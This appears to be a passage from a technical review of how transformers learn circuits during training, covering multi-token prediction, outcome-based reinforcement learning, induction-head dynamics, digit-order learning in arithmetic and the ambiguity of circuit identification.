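Intermediate targets don't have to appear in the text before the answer. In multi-token prediction, the model has extra output heads (readouts, not attention heads) that predict later tokens from the same position. These heads add training targets, and the model can generate text without them.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this question on star graphs, in which several paths leave a start node and the model must write the one that leads to a given end node. Only the first choice is hard, since every later node has a single outgoing edge. With teacher forcing, the model can learn to follow those edges without learning to choose the path.

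On a star graph with two paths of five nodes each, models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, as if choosing at random. Models that also predicted one further token reached 100% with half a million examples. When Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a binary tree, which requires a choice at every step, next-token training began to work but usually still did worse than training that included the further token.

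The advantage varied across other tasks. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. In logic puzzles with seven true-or-false variables, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

**The reverse circuit.** The theory uses the smallest star graph, with start S, two middle nodes M and N, and two ends E and F. A prompt might list the edges S M, M E, S N and N F, followed by the requested end E and the start S:

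$$\text{S M M E S N N F E S}$$

The model now has to predict M. The first layer of the circuit is a previous-token head, as in an induction head, so the last position retrieves E and the earlier E, at position 4, retrieves M. In the second layer, the last position attends to the E at position 4 and copies M, the token before the match, whereas an induction head would copy the token after it.

The extra output head reads the first layer's result directly, and its target is E. At the start of training, attention is uniform. In this prompt, the gradient to the first layer raises the scores of both E's equally, since either would supply the right token. In other prompts, the edges come in a different order, so the first E's position varies, but the requested end is always one position back. Averaged over prompts, the score for attending one position back rises at a rate of 0.4, while the scores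 for attending further back fall at an average rate of about 0.04.

Huang and colleagues prove that this makes the first layer a previous-token head. They then freeze that layer and prove that training on the ordinary output makes the second layer match E. Freezing the first layer imposes the order in which the layers learn. The proof also assumes that attention scores in the first layer depend only on the distance between positions. Without this assumption, training the last position to attend to the position before it wouldn't teach position 4 to do the same.

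When the model is trained only on next-token prediction, the first layer receives a gradient only through the second layer, and that gradient is misleading. The untrained second layer averages over all positions, and the target, M, is never one position back from the end of the prompt. According to the theorem, training therefore lowers the score for attending one position back and raises the scores for attending further back, where M might be.

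This second theorem is weaker than the first. By the paper's formulas, the misleading push is only about 0.007, and even its direction depends on assuming that M has the same initial probability for every prompt. The proof also covers only the prediction of M, but the paper's next-token loss also includes the next prediction, E. When the model makes that prediction, E is one position back, and at the starting weights this part of the loss pushes towards the previous position several times more strongly. The theorem therefore doesn't establish why next-token training fails, although the experiments show clearly that it does.

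The circuit in the proof also predicts only the hard token correctly. After M, the first layer still retrieves E from one position back, so the model outputs M again. The gradient that would correct this error is almost zero.

In their reduced two-layer model, Huang and colleagues found the predicted attention pattern with multi-token training but not without it. They also trained a standard eight-layer transformer on star graphs with five paths of five nodes. With next-token prediction, it got 97% of training examples right but only 20% of test examples. When it predicted three tokens at a time, it got every training and test example right.

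At the hard step, the successful model attended mainly to the end node in layers 3 and 4, while the other attended to the start node in layers 7 and 8. This suggests that the successful model works from the goal, but it is only a partial check of the circuit. The attention maps average over eight heads and don't show the model tracing edges backwards, and Huang and colleagues didn't intervene on any head. The training signal must also differ from the one in the proof, because the three targets at the hard step are the middle nodes of the path and don't include the end node.

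### Reward for the final answer alone

In all these cases, the training data contain the right steps. Reinforcement learning can work without them, because the model writes its own steps and gets a reward only if the final answer is correct. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., 2026) proves when this reward is enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to reason step by step.

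Each prompt lists the edges of two separate chains of $n$ nodes and names a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward of 1 if that end belongs to the chain it started on. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can name the right end immediately for chains of every length, but one layer is enough if the model writes the intermediate nodes first. The reward doesn't favour short solutions, so a model that wanders back and forth along the right chain can also score almost perfectly.

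What the model learns depends on how far from the end the training examples start. In a simplified version, suppose that the model steps forward with probability $q$ and otherwise loses its place, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts $m$ steps from the end, its expected reward is

$$\frac{1+q^m}{2}$$

At $q=0.8$, the slope with respect to $q$ is 0.5 for one step, 0.14 for 20 steps and about $10^{-8}$ for 100 steps. Long examples alone therefore provide almost no information about whether stepping forward helps, but short examples do provide it. Because the model treats all nodes alike, a forward step that it learns near the end of a chain works equally well far from the end.

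The theorems show that if a fixed share of the examples start within a constant number of steps of the end, the probability of a forward step approaches 1 in time of order $n^2$. But if every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in $n$. Easy examples thus play the same role here as intermediate targets do in the parity proofs.

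The proof assumes that the model initially prefers forward steps to backward ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues also use linear attention, train only the attention matrix and follow exact expected gradients. The positive theorem excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, but they think this restriction is an artefact of the proof. In experiments with one-layer models on the same task, the main results held when they trained both matrices from small random weights and estimated the gradients from samples.

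For a behavioural check, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations in which one variable depends on others. The reward covered only the final answer and its format. They tested every model on problems of the hardest level:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

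The third row is the most informative because training on easier problems alone worked far better than training on the test level. Including easy problems also helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems constant. But the theorem describes a near-total lack of learning for long chains, which doesn't match the 52.9% here, and training only on very easy problems failed.

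They then looked at how the trained model solved problems with a single chain of dependencies. Another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as first tracing the chain back from the requested variable and then calculating the values in forward order. The tree proof of Yang and colleagues has the same two stages, but in that proof the training data supply both. This is evidence only about the model's behaviour, because the written solutions show the order of the steps but not which attention heads carry them out.

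## Can theory predict which circuit forms and when?

Most proofs so far analyze how one circuit forms on one task, so they can't explain why training produces that circuit when others would also work. Models can often learn more than one circuit for the same task. Li and colleagues found that changing the order of the training data was enough to change which algorithm a model learned for composing permutations. To predict which one it learns, a theory has to analyze several possible circuits together.

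In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Musat, Pimentel and colleagues try to predict which circuit forms and when for a broad class of lookup tasks. They generalise the symmetry argument that reduced an induction head to three numbers in the 2025 proof.

### A few numbers in place of a weight matrix

The theory covers tasks in which the model predicts the next token from a list of short blocks of tokens. In the simplest case, each block is a pair, and the model completes the last pair as an induction head would. The theory also covers $k$-hop tasks and $n$-gram tasks. In an $n$-gram task, the model has to match all but the last token of a longer block.

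Some common tokens have a usual partner, which the model can memorise. Relabelling these tokens leaves the data distribution unchanged if it maps partners to partners. Each block starts at a random position, so shifting all the positions also leaves the distribution unchanged. As in the 2025 proof, the gradient averaged over the distribution must have the same symmetries.

Suppose there are four common tokens, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with $a$ and $b$ as one pair and $c$ and $d$ as the other. A matrix that links tokens to tokens has 16 entries. If swapping $a$ with $b$, or one pair with the other, leaves the matrix unchanged, it must have the form

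$$\begin{pmatrix} x & y & z & z\\ y & x & z & z\\ z & z & x & y\\ z & z & y & x\end{pmatrix}$$

Three numbers remain, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and $z$ drops out if the embeddings average to zero. The number $x$ sets how strongly the matrix matches a token with itself, and $y$ sets how strongly it matches a token with its partner. By the same reasoning, the match between two positions depends only on how far back one is from the other, up to the length of a block.

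Musat and colleagues use the coordinate $\delta$ for the strength of the partner map in the readout matrix. The map adds $\delta$ to the score of the current token's partner. With 16 possible answers and all other scores at zero, the partner's probability is 0.06 at $\delta=0$ and 0.91 at $\delta=5$. Every pair shares the same $\delta$, so this one number measures how well the model has memorised all of them.

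Later layers can apply the same elementary operations to whatever earlier heads retrieved, so deeper models have more coordinates. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 coordinates. The coordinates describe a flat subspace of the possible weights, which Musat and colleagues call an invariant manifold. They prove that if the weights start in this subspace, they stay in it throughout gradient descent.

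Musat and colleagues prove that weights starting on the manifold stay there during training, but ordinary random weights start outside it. They acknowledge that only their experiments show training moving weights towards the manifold. In a two-layer model, the weights became more closely aligned with it as training went on.

The proof also fixes the output-value matrices and assumes that the embeddings are mutually orthogonal and sum to zero. Nonzero vectors cannot satisfy both conditions. The conflict is small when the vocabulary is large, and keeping $z$ as an extra coordinate should remove it.

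A proposed extension to MLPs has a more serious problem, because it assumes that rotating the position coordinates before a neuron's nonlinearity gives the same result as rotating them afterwards. This is false for ReLU neurons. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 90 degrees and then applying the ReLU gives $(1,1)$, but applying the ReLU first gives $(0,1)$. So far, the theory is well supported only for attention.

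### How memorising slows the induction head

Musat and colleagues use the coordinates to study a model that can complete a pair in two ways. It can copy the partner from the prompt with an induction head, which requires three coordinates ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, much as in the 2025 proof), or it can recall the usual partner, which requires only $\delta$. Recall fails for rare tokens, whose embeddings change with every sequence, and for common tokens that have an unusual partner in the prompt.

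In their experiments $\delta$ grows first. Once it is large, the model already answers some prompts correctly, and those prompts stop contributing to the gradient for the induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of questions about rare tokens and $f_v$ the probability that a common token has an unusual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that, for a large vocabulary and a fully formed memory, memorising multiplies the induction head's gradient by

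$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

With $f_r=0.1$ and $f_v=0.2$, the factor is 0.28, so the head would grow at just over a quarter of its usual speed. A second theorem shows that repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in a long prompt makes the gradient about $b$ times larger.

Earlier experiments had already found that rare tokens, repetition and varying labels all help in-context learning emerge. The theorems explain this pattern and add the exact size of the effect. The run that Musat and colleagues describe in detail hardly tests that size, because 90% of its tokens were rare and partners never varied. The predicted factor there is 0.9, too close to 1 to make much difference. A better test would vary $f_r$ and $f_v$ and compare when the head forms.

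The run does support the choice of coordinates. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ grew much, and training looked much the same when the researchers reset all the other weights to zero after every step. With only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ left, the trained model still got 75% of in-context questions right, compared with 77% for the full model. Removing any one of the three reduced this to 5% or less. With $\delta$ alone, the model got 99% of the memorised pairs right, but the full model got only 22% because the induction head mostly overrode the memory.

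All this took place in the simplified model that the theory describes, so these are own-model checks.

### Three possible induction heads

In a three-layer model with one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. To find out what determines which pair it uses, Musat and colleagues trained several thousand copies of the model on a task with rare tokens only. They varied the starting strength of two coordinates, the match between layers 1 and 2 and the match between layers 2 and 3, and set the rest to zero.

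The starting values determined which circuit formed, and some of the boundaries between outcomes were sharp. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 formed when its own coordinates started out large. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 was more likely to form when the match between layers 1 and 2 started out large, even though it doesn't use that match. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both matches to start out large.

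Musat and colleagues suggest that shared components explain this. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so they can help each other form. The third circuit uses layer 2 as the previous-token head and interferes with both. If the third circuit starts strong, it might suppress the one in layers 1 and 3, which would allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to form.

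This explanation came after the experiment, and no formula predicts from the starting weights which circuit will form. The researchers found the boundaries between outcomes by running the training equations. They also forced the weights back onto seven chosen coordinates after every step, so the boundaries may not apply to a model that starts from ordinary random weights.

### Finding a circuit in the weights

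The coordinates can also help identify a circuit after training. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer attention-only models on two-hop lookup and projected their weights onto the 1,428 coordinates that the theory allows. They then repeatedly removed the coordinate that seemed to matter least, until further removals did too much damage.

| Weights kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
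| All trained weights | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| All 1,428 coordinates | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Coordinates left by the search | 92.2% (7 left) | 84.4% (5 left) |
| The four expected from a standard construction | 59.4% | 71.9% |

Projecting the weights did not reduce accuracy, which is good evidence that the trained circuits lie on the manifold. The last row shows that the textbook circuit is only part of what the models learned. Without the extra coordinates, the first model loses about a third of its accuracy, although the main text describes them as only marginally helpful.

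The two models also learned different circuits, one using layers 1, 3 and 4 and the other using layers 1, 2 and 3. In the second model, the remaining coordinates imply that the bridge looks up its own end in layer 2, and the query reads that result in layer 3. In Guo and colleagues' two-hop model, the query instead followed the links one at a time. The order of the links may explain the difference. Musat and colleagues put the second link before the first, so the bridge could attend to it, whereas Guo and colleagues always put the second link after the first.

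### A rival that helps

In the two-layer theory, memorising only slows the induction head. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found a case where a rival strategy also helps. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on prompts with two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image of one of the two characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either read the label from the prompt or memorise it.

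The model first learned to read the label from the prompt, then gradually switched to a hybrid strategy. It had memorized which label belonged to the character, but it could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt, the model gave the label indicated by the prompt early in training and the memorized label later.

Both strategies use the same heads in layer 2, which attend to a label and copy it. The change happens in layer 1, whose heads first attend to the previous token and later to their own position. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting the final layer 2 into earlier checkpoints, which hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial learning phase. When they held layer 1 at its weights from a given checkpoint, the model kept the strategy it had at that checkpoint.

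They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In their setup, in-context learning can't emerge quickly without the hybrid strategy, which slowly builds the layer 2 heads that both need. The memory in Musat and colleagues' theory goes straight from the current token to the readout without attention, so it builds nothing that an induction head could reuse. Whether a competing strategy helps or hinders a circuit seems to depend on the parts they share.

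Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of these interactions after seeing them, so its fit to the original runs isn't a prediction. But they then used the model to choose a new experiment, in which they made the image in the prompt identical to the one in the question. This removed the hybrid strategy's long-run advantage, and in-context learning persisted.

### Why parts might come before the whole

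Theories of timing often start from the idea that a network learns the parts of a function before the whole, as when addition came before the lookup of variables in *Assign and Add*. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis in work on simpler networks, beginning with *The Staircase Property* (2021). Let each input bit be +1 or −1, and consider the target

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

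The first bit is correlated with the target by itself, so gradient descent can find it. Once the network represents $x_1$, it needs only one more bit to build the second term, and then one more for the third. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone is a parity, so there are no simpler terms to learn first. Abbe and colleagues proved that networks with a particular structure can learn staircase functions efficiently when trained layer by layer.

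In 2023 they introduced a measure called the leap, the largest number of new bits that the network has to find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has leap 1 and the product alone has leap 3. They conjectured that training time on $d$ random input bits grows roughly as $d^{\max(\mathrm{leap},\,2)}$, so doubling the number of bits would multiply the time by about four for the staircase and eight for the product. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks without attention, assuming Gaussian inputs and further conditions on the training procedure.

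A network first learns whatever already helps to predict the training target. The theory doesn't imply that this will be what a person would regard as the parts. The distinction matters for arithmetic, where people work in a fixed order.

### Addition from the highest digit down

People add from the units upwards because each column may pass a carry to the next. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. Models trained to write the units first still learned the digits in this order, but more slowly.

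A sum of two single digits, $a+b$, shows why. If $a$ is 9, the tens digit of the answer is 1 for nine of the ten possible values of $b$. If $a$ is 0, the tens digit is never 1. So $a$ alone helps to predict the tens digit, but not the units digit, which is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9 whatever $a$ is. But if $a$ is 9 and there is no carry, the units digit must be 9. A model that can already predict the carry can therefore learn something about the units digit from $a$.

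Zhao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for four numbers. A single input digit gives information about the thousands digit of the answer, but it gives information about a lower digit only if the carry out of that column is known. During training, the models' predictions came to reflect these relationships one at a time, in step with the drops in loss. This order is the reverse of the human procedure, but each new step relies on one already learned, as in a staircase.

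The researchers found this explanation after seeing the order in which the model learned the digits, but they could still test it. If learning the lower digits depends on learning the thousands digit, disrupting the thousands digit should prevent it. When they replaced the thousands digit with a random digit from 0 to 3, most of the lower digits stayed near chance for hundreds of thousands of steps. The random targets might have harmed training by adding noise, so in another run they kept the correct digit but removed it from the loss. The error on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, which is chance. This is good evidence for the dependence, although it doesn't show how the model represents the carry.

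The order of learning differed on other tasks. Models trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the units digit of the answer early, probably because it depends on only two input digits. They learned the remaining digits from the most significant down.

In comparison and sorting, models learned several skills at once, and these could interfere. Models that compared four-digit numbers first learned to rank pairs that differ only in the thousands digit, such as 5241 and 6241. Around step 200 they temporarily got worse at this, apparently because they were learning to answer "equal" and the other three digits in these pairs matched. Sorting models learned the lengths of the numbers early and then all four digit positions together. They sometimes swapped digits between numbers, which could turn 5293 and 5241 into 5291 and 5243. Zhao and colleagues use the term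 "shattered compositionality" mainly for cases like these, where partly learned skills don't settle into a stable hierarchy.

### From a rough answer to an exact one

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) looked for stages in how a transformer learns a task called Alchemy. Eight stones sit at the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube. The stones and the effects of the potions vary between puzzles, so the model must infer them from examples in the prompt. The model had four layers and about 2 million parameters.

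In one experiment, the prompt gave the effect of each potion used alone, and the model had to predict the result of using two to five in a row. The model first learned to choose from the eight stones in the prompt rather than all 108 possible stones. It then learned which three or four of them that many potions could produce, and finally which one was right.

Some of this progression from coarse to fine follows from the definitions, although it looks like learning parts before the whole. The right stone is always reachable and always in the prompt, so accuracy on the exact stone can never exceed accuracy on the broader sets. The stages also show that the model narrows down the answer, but not whether it works out the intermediate stones.

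Longer sequences didn't take noticeably longer to learn, which is surprising if a model builds them up move by move. Saha and colleagues suspect the shape of the graph is responsible. On a cube, the order of moves along different edges doesn't affect the endpoint, so a model could find it without tracing the path.

The reverse task, working out what a single potion does from a prompt that shows only sequences of potions, was harder. Longer sequences delayed learning, and for many epochs the model got one answer in eight right, as if guessing among the stones in the prompt.

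In a third experiment, the model learned two stages in the reverse of the expected order. The researchers removed all examples of one pair of opposite potions, which split the cube into two halves of four stones, and then asked the model about one of the missing potions. The right answer was always in the other half. The model learned which stone would be right within that half between about epochs 100 and 240. It learned to choose that half later, between about epochs 220 and 320.

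Saha and colleagues trace this to a reward value attached to each stone, which reveals its neighbours on the cube. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own half and only one is in the correct half, so a model that guesses among them will choose the correct half a third of the time, less often than by chance. The model's accuracy at choosing the half did dip. When they hid the reward of the queried stone at test time, the two stages changed places. They proposed this explanation after seeing the unexpected order, and the test supports it. No theory had predicted the stages.

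### The same parts in a different order

Two tasks with the same number of hops can produce different learning curves. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two tasks with one to four hops. In the number task, each number is how many positions the model must jump back. In the letter task, each pair of letters determines which pair to visit next.

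The model learned the number task one hop at a time, as one would expect if parts are learned first. In the letter task, it learned all four lengths almost simultaneously. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this difference to when the attention heads form. Each extra hop in the number task needs another head that attends by position, and these heads formed one after another. In the letter task, every length depends on a last-layer head that formed after the others. Their explanation, which they inferred from the trained models, does not cover why that head forms so late.

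The frequency of each part in the training data also matters. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, treat training as the sudden acquisition of separate computations. From an approximation to gradient descent, they derive that the time to acquire a computation $q$ is

$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need $q$, and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Learning a part makes the whole easier and so lowers its $\kappa$. But a whole that appears often enough can still come first.

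They tested this on networks that learned many small functions of bits. Among 64 equally complex functions, the networks generally learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. In another test, each "child" function combined the output of a "parent" with a new parity. When questions about children were 1.1 times as common as questions about parents, the networks learned the parents first. At a ratio of 5, they learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the parent.

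The formula gives the direction of both effects without using these results. To predict the ratio at which the order flips, Minniti and colleagues would also need to know $\kappa$ for each child, with and without its parent, before training begins.

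## How much does a match between proof and circuit show?

Some trained transformers contain roughly the circuit that a proof predicts, but the match can be misleading. The proof analyzes a simplified form of training, so ordinary training may have produced the circuit for other reasons. The circuit researchers find also depends on how they look for it.

Researchers can address the first problem by removing one simplification at a time. Most checks so far have removed several at once. Wang and colleagues, for example, added MLPs and normalisation and switched to Adam in a single step. If the model still behaves as predicted, the simplifications together did little harm, but if it doesn't, we can't tell which one was responsible.

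### Simplifications that mostly affect speed

The induction head has formed under more of these changes than any other circuit. It still formed when Bietti and colleagues trained all the weights together, including the embeddings, in a model with an MLP and normalisation. So whether it forms doesn't seem to depend on layer-by-layer training or frozen embeddings, at least with one head per layer.

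Switching between Adam and plain gradient descent can greatly change how fast a model learns, as it did on the plateau that Wang, E and colleagues studied. The optimiser may also affect the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, on attention without a softmax. In that theory the model learns all its heads at the same time, and the same thing happened in an experiment that dropped one of the theory's simplifying assumptions. The stages derived for ordinary gradient descent may therefore not occur with every optimiser.

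Many proofs leave out normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) show how normalisation can disrupt training. They trained a small transformer on strings of 12 digits to output the sum of the first five, modulo 2 or 3. The embeddings had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot every step of the computation at every epoch.

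The loss sometimes jumped and then recovered, and some of these spikes were traced to normalisation. If a vector of length 0.01 points right, an update that moves it 0.02 to the left reverses its direction. The normalised vector then changes from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$, and every later layer receives the opposite input. The same update to a vector of length 1 leaves the normalised vector unchanged. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, which is not true of normalisation when the vector is close to zero.

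A 2026 workshop version of the study, *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, attributes the spikes to normalisation layers, but the earlier paper also traced some of them to steep decision boundaries in the MLP. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) found no spikes with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, while optimisers that rescale each weight's step by its recent gradients, as Adam does, made spikes worse. Spikes also occurred in models without MLPs.

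In the runs by Odonnat and colleagues, large updates after a spike returned the model to where it had been, so the spikes seem to affect the course of training more than the final model. Their diagnosis of the spikes comes from inspecting the model before and after each one. A stronger test would be to smooth the normalisation near zero, as they suggest, and see whether the spikes disappear while the circuit stays the same.

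### Simplifications that change the solution

Many proofs treat the key-query matrix as a single set of weights, but real transformers multiply two matrices to get it. A one-number example shows why this matters. Let $w = ab$, and start with $a=b>0$. Gradient descent with very small steps changes a merged weight at the rate $-L'(w)$, where $L'$ is the slope of the loss. If $a$ and $b$ train separately, their product changes at the rate

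$$\dot w = -(a^2+b^2)\,L'(w) = -2w\,L'(w)$$

The separate weights train 50 times more slowly than the merged one at $w=0.01$, but four times faster at $w=2$. The logarithm in the plateau formula of Wang, E and colleagues came from this kind of product, so merging the two weights would remove that source of delay.

When a weight is a single number, merging or separating its factors changes only the speed of training. In a matrix, each direction has its own speed, so training can also end at a different solution. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, tested this with a one-layer model on one kind of sequence task. The model had to predict a token that depended on which of four classes the sequence belonged to. Each class had ten tokens of its own, and ten more tokens appeared in all classes and carried no information. The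 researchers either merged or separated the key-query weights, did the same with the output-value weights, and trained each of the four resulting versions until its loss was almost zero.

All four versions predicted well. Models with merged output-value weights attended mainly to the informative tokens, but the standard design, which keeps both sets of weights separate, often gave the right answer while attending little to those tokens.

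To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on informative tokens and trained only the output-value weights. With separate weights, the loss was already near zero at a share of 0.2, and raising the share beyond 0.4 helped little. The merged weights learned more slowly, so sharper attention kept reducing the loss for longer. Under this explanation, how fast the output-value weights learn affects how sharp attention becomes, and speeding up the key-query weights should sharpen attention in any version. It did, with no loss of accuracy, and they report similar effects on real text.

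The effect of merging the key and query weights may depend on the amount of data. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared merged and separate weights in attention without a softmax. With plentiful data both reached similar solutions, but with scarce data the separate weights generalised better. A match in attention patterns between a merged model and an ordinary transformer therefore needs more support than a match in accuracy.

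Leaving the MLP out of a proof can also change which component learns what. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) studies a one-layer model with a simplified, linear feedforward layer, trained on a recall task with noise. It proves that the feedforward layer learns the association with the noise first, while attention is still almost uniform. A proof without that layer would either miss this split between the feedforward layer and attention or have to assign the noise association to another matrix.

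Freezing the embeddings does no harm for the induction head, but it would rule out the circuit that Odonnat and colleagues found. In their task, the answer depends only on the first five of twelve digits, regardless of their order. In the ideal circuit, which they call a clustering head, the embeddings of the first five positions must move to one point during training, and those of the other seven to another, so that attention can select the first five. When the digits are 0 and 1, the output of attention falls into one of six clusters, depending on how many of the five digits are 1, and the MLP maps each cluster to its answer.

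These models typically learned the clusters first and fitted the MLP afterwards, from the input towards the output. The induction head studied by Bietti and colleagues formed in the opposite order. Learning clearly doesn't always work backwards from the output, but the tasks and architectures differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the order.

The trained models also differed from the ideal circuit. Some attended partly to irrelevant digits, and the value matrix cancelled their effect. Others had more than six clusters because they hadn't fully learned to ignore the order. The final attention pattern resembled the random initial one, which suggests that the starting weights helped determine which variant each model learned. Proofs that start from zero weights remove this source of variation, so they may predict one solution where ordinary training produces several.

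### Two circuits that pass the same test

Suppose that, in the earlier prompt about John, football and Sunday, the model has also memorised that John plays on Sunday. One set of heads follows the two links, and an MLP recalls the memorised answer. Each adds 6 to Sunday's score, and the other six days score 0.

| Components left in the model | Probability of Sunday |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.99996 |
| Lookup only | 0.985 |
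| Memory only | 0.985 |
| Neither | 0.143 |

Keeping only the lookup is enough to produce the answer, and so is keeping only the memory. The two circuits share no components and support opposite claims about whether the model composes facts. Removing one at a time doesn't resolve the conflict, because the other still produces the answer. It can be resolved with a prompt for which the two circuits favor different answers. If the game is on Monday, the lookup supports Monday and the memory supports Sunday, and the model gives each day a probability of about 0.5.

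In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how common this kind of ambiguity is, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR correctly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with its activations.

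They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as its variables would. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Larger networks had more possible circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

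These counts overstate the disagreement because two explanations count as different even if they share most of their neurons. The networks were also tiny and had no attention. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network trained on images of digits, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show that it does.

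They also discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The choice of explanation matters more for a proof about training, which is meant to show that gradient descent built a particular computation. Evidence that fits another computation equally well doesn't support that conclusion.

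A proof can specify which matrix should hold which pairs before anyone looks at the trained weights. This is an advantage because far fewer explanations will meet that standard than will reproduce the right answers.

### How the comparison affects the result

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that even the claim that two models share a circuit can depend on a minor choice. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. One model was ordinary, and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each model's extracted circuit and compared the top ten.

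Sheng and Fu measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. However, many heads had equal scores, and ties went to the lower-numbered head. That rule favours the same heads in both models even if the models have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

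They also compared groups of connections between components. The overlap was 0.163, but random selection weighted by the same scores gave 0.155. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model produced an overlap of about 0.8, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 at 75% sparsity. An overlap score is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Researchers who compare trained weights with a proof should likewise report how well a wrong prediction would have scored. Exoo and colleagues did something similar when they shuffled the numbers in their test of the addition circuit.

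Other claims held up better. Some proofs in the study combined several rules, and their circuits contained components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. When Sheng and Fu removed all these extra components from the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%. This is fairly direct evidence that combining rules required components beyond those used for each rule alone. However, results varied by task when they removed fewer of the extra components and compared the effect with removing other components of the same kind.

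They recommend that researchers state which circuit they report, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and what baseline they used.

### What an idealised proof is good for

An idealised model lets researchers isolate a cause that they can't isolate in a full transformer, where everything changes at once. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), for example, studies modular addition in a one-layer transformer with constant attention and two-dimensional embeddings, which formed circles and grids after training. The paper then simulated particles that moved under only two forces, clustering and alignment. The particles formed the same patterns, so those two forces are enough to produce them, whatever else happens during training.

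Idealisation also gives predictions precise enough for experiments to refute, such as Lavie and colleagues' data threshold and Muşat and colleagues' quadratic law for formation time. An experiment could find a different exponent from the predicted one, whereas almost any result would be consistent with a vague claim that circuits form in stages.

Removing the simplifications makes strong results harder to prove. Odonnat and colleagues analysed nearly the full architecture they trained, but could prove only weak results. They proved that clustering heads are among the points where the gradient is zero, and that the size of the gradient has an upper limit that shrinks as predictions improve. Neither result shows that training reaches a clustering head from a random start.

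The most serious objection to idealised proofs is that the set-up may already contain the solution. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the query and key matrices of a model without a softmax start as small multiples of the identity. This fixes the directions along which the model processes its input, and training only changes their strengths. If a trained transformer used the same directions, the match would not be evidence about how gradient descent finds them, because in the theory they are fixed before training begins.

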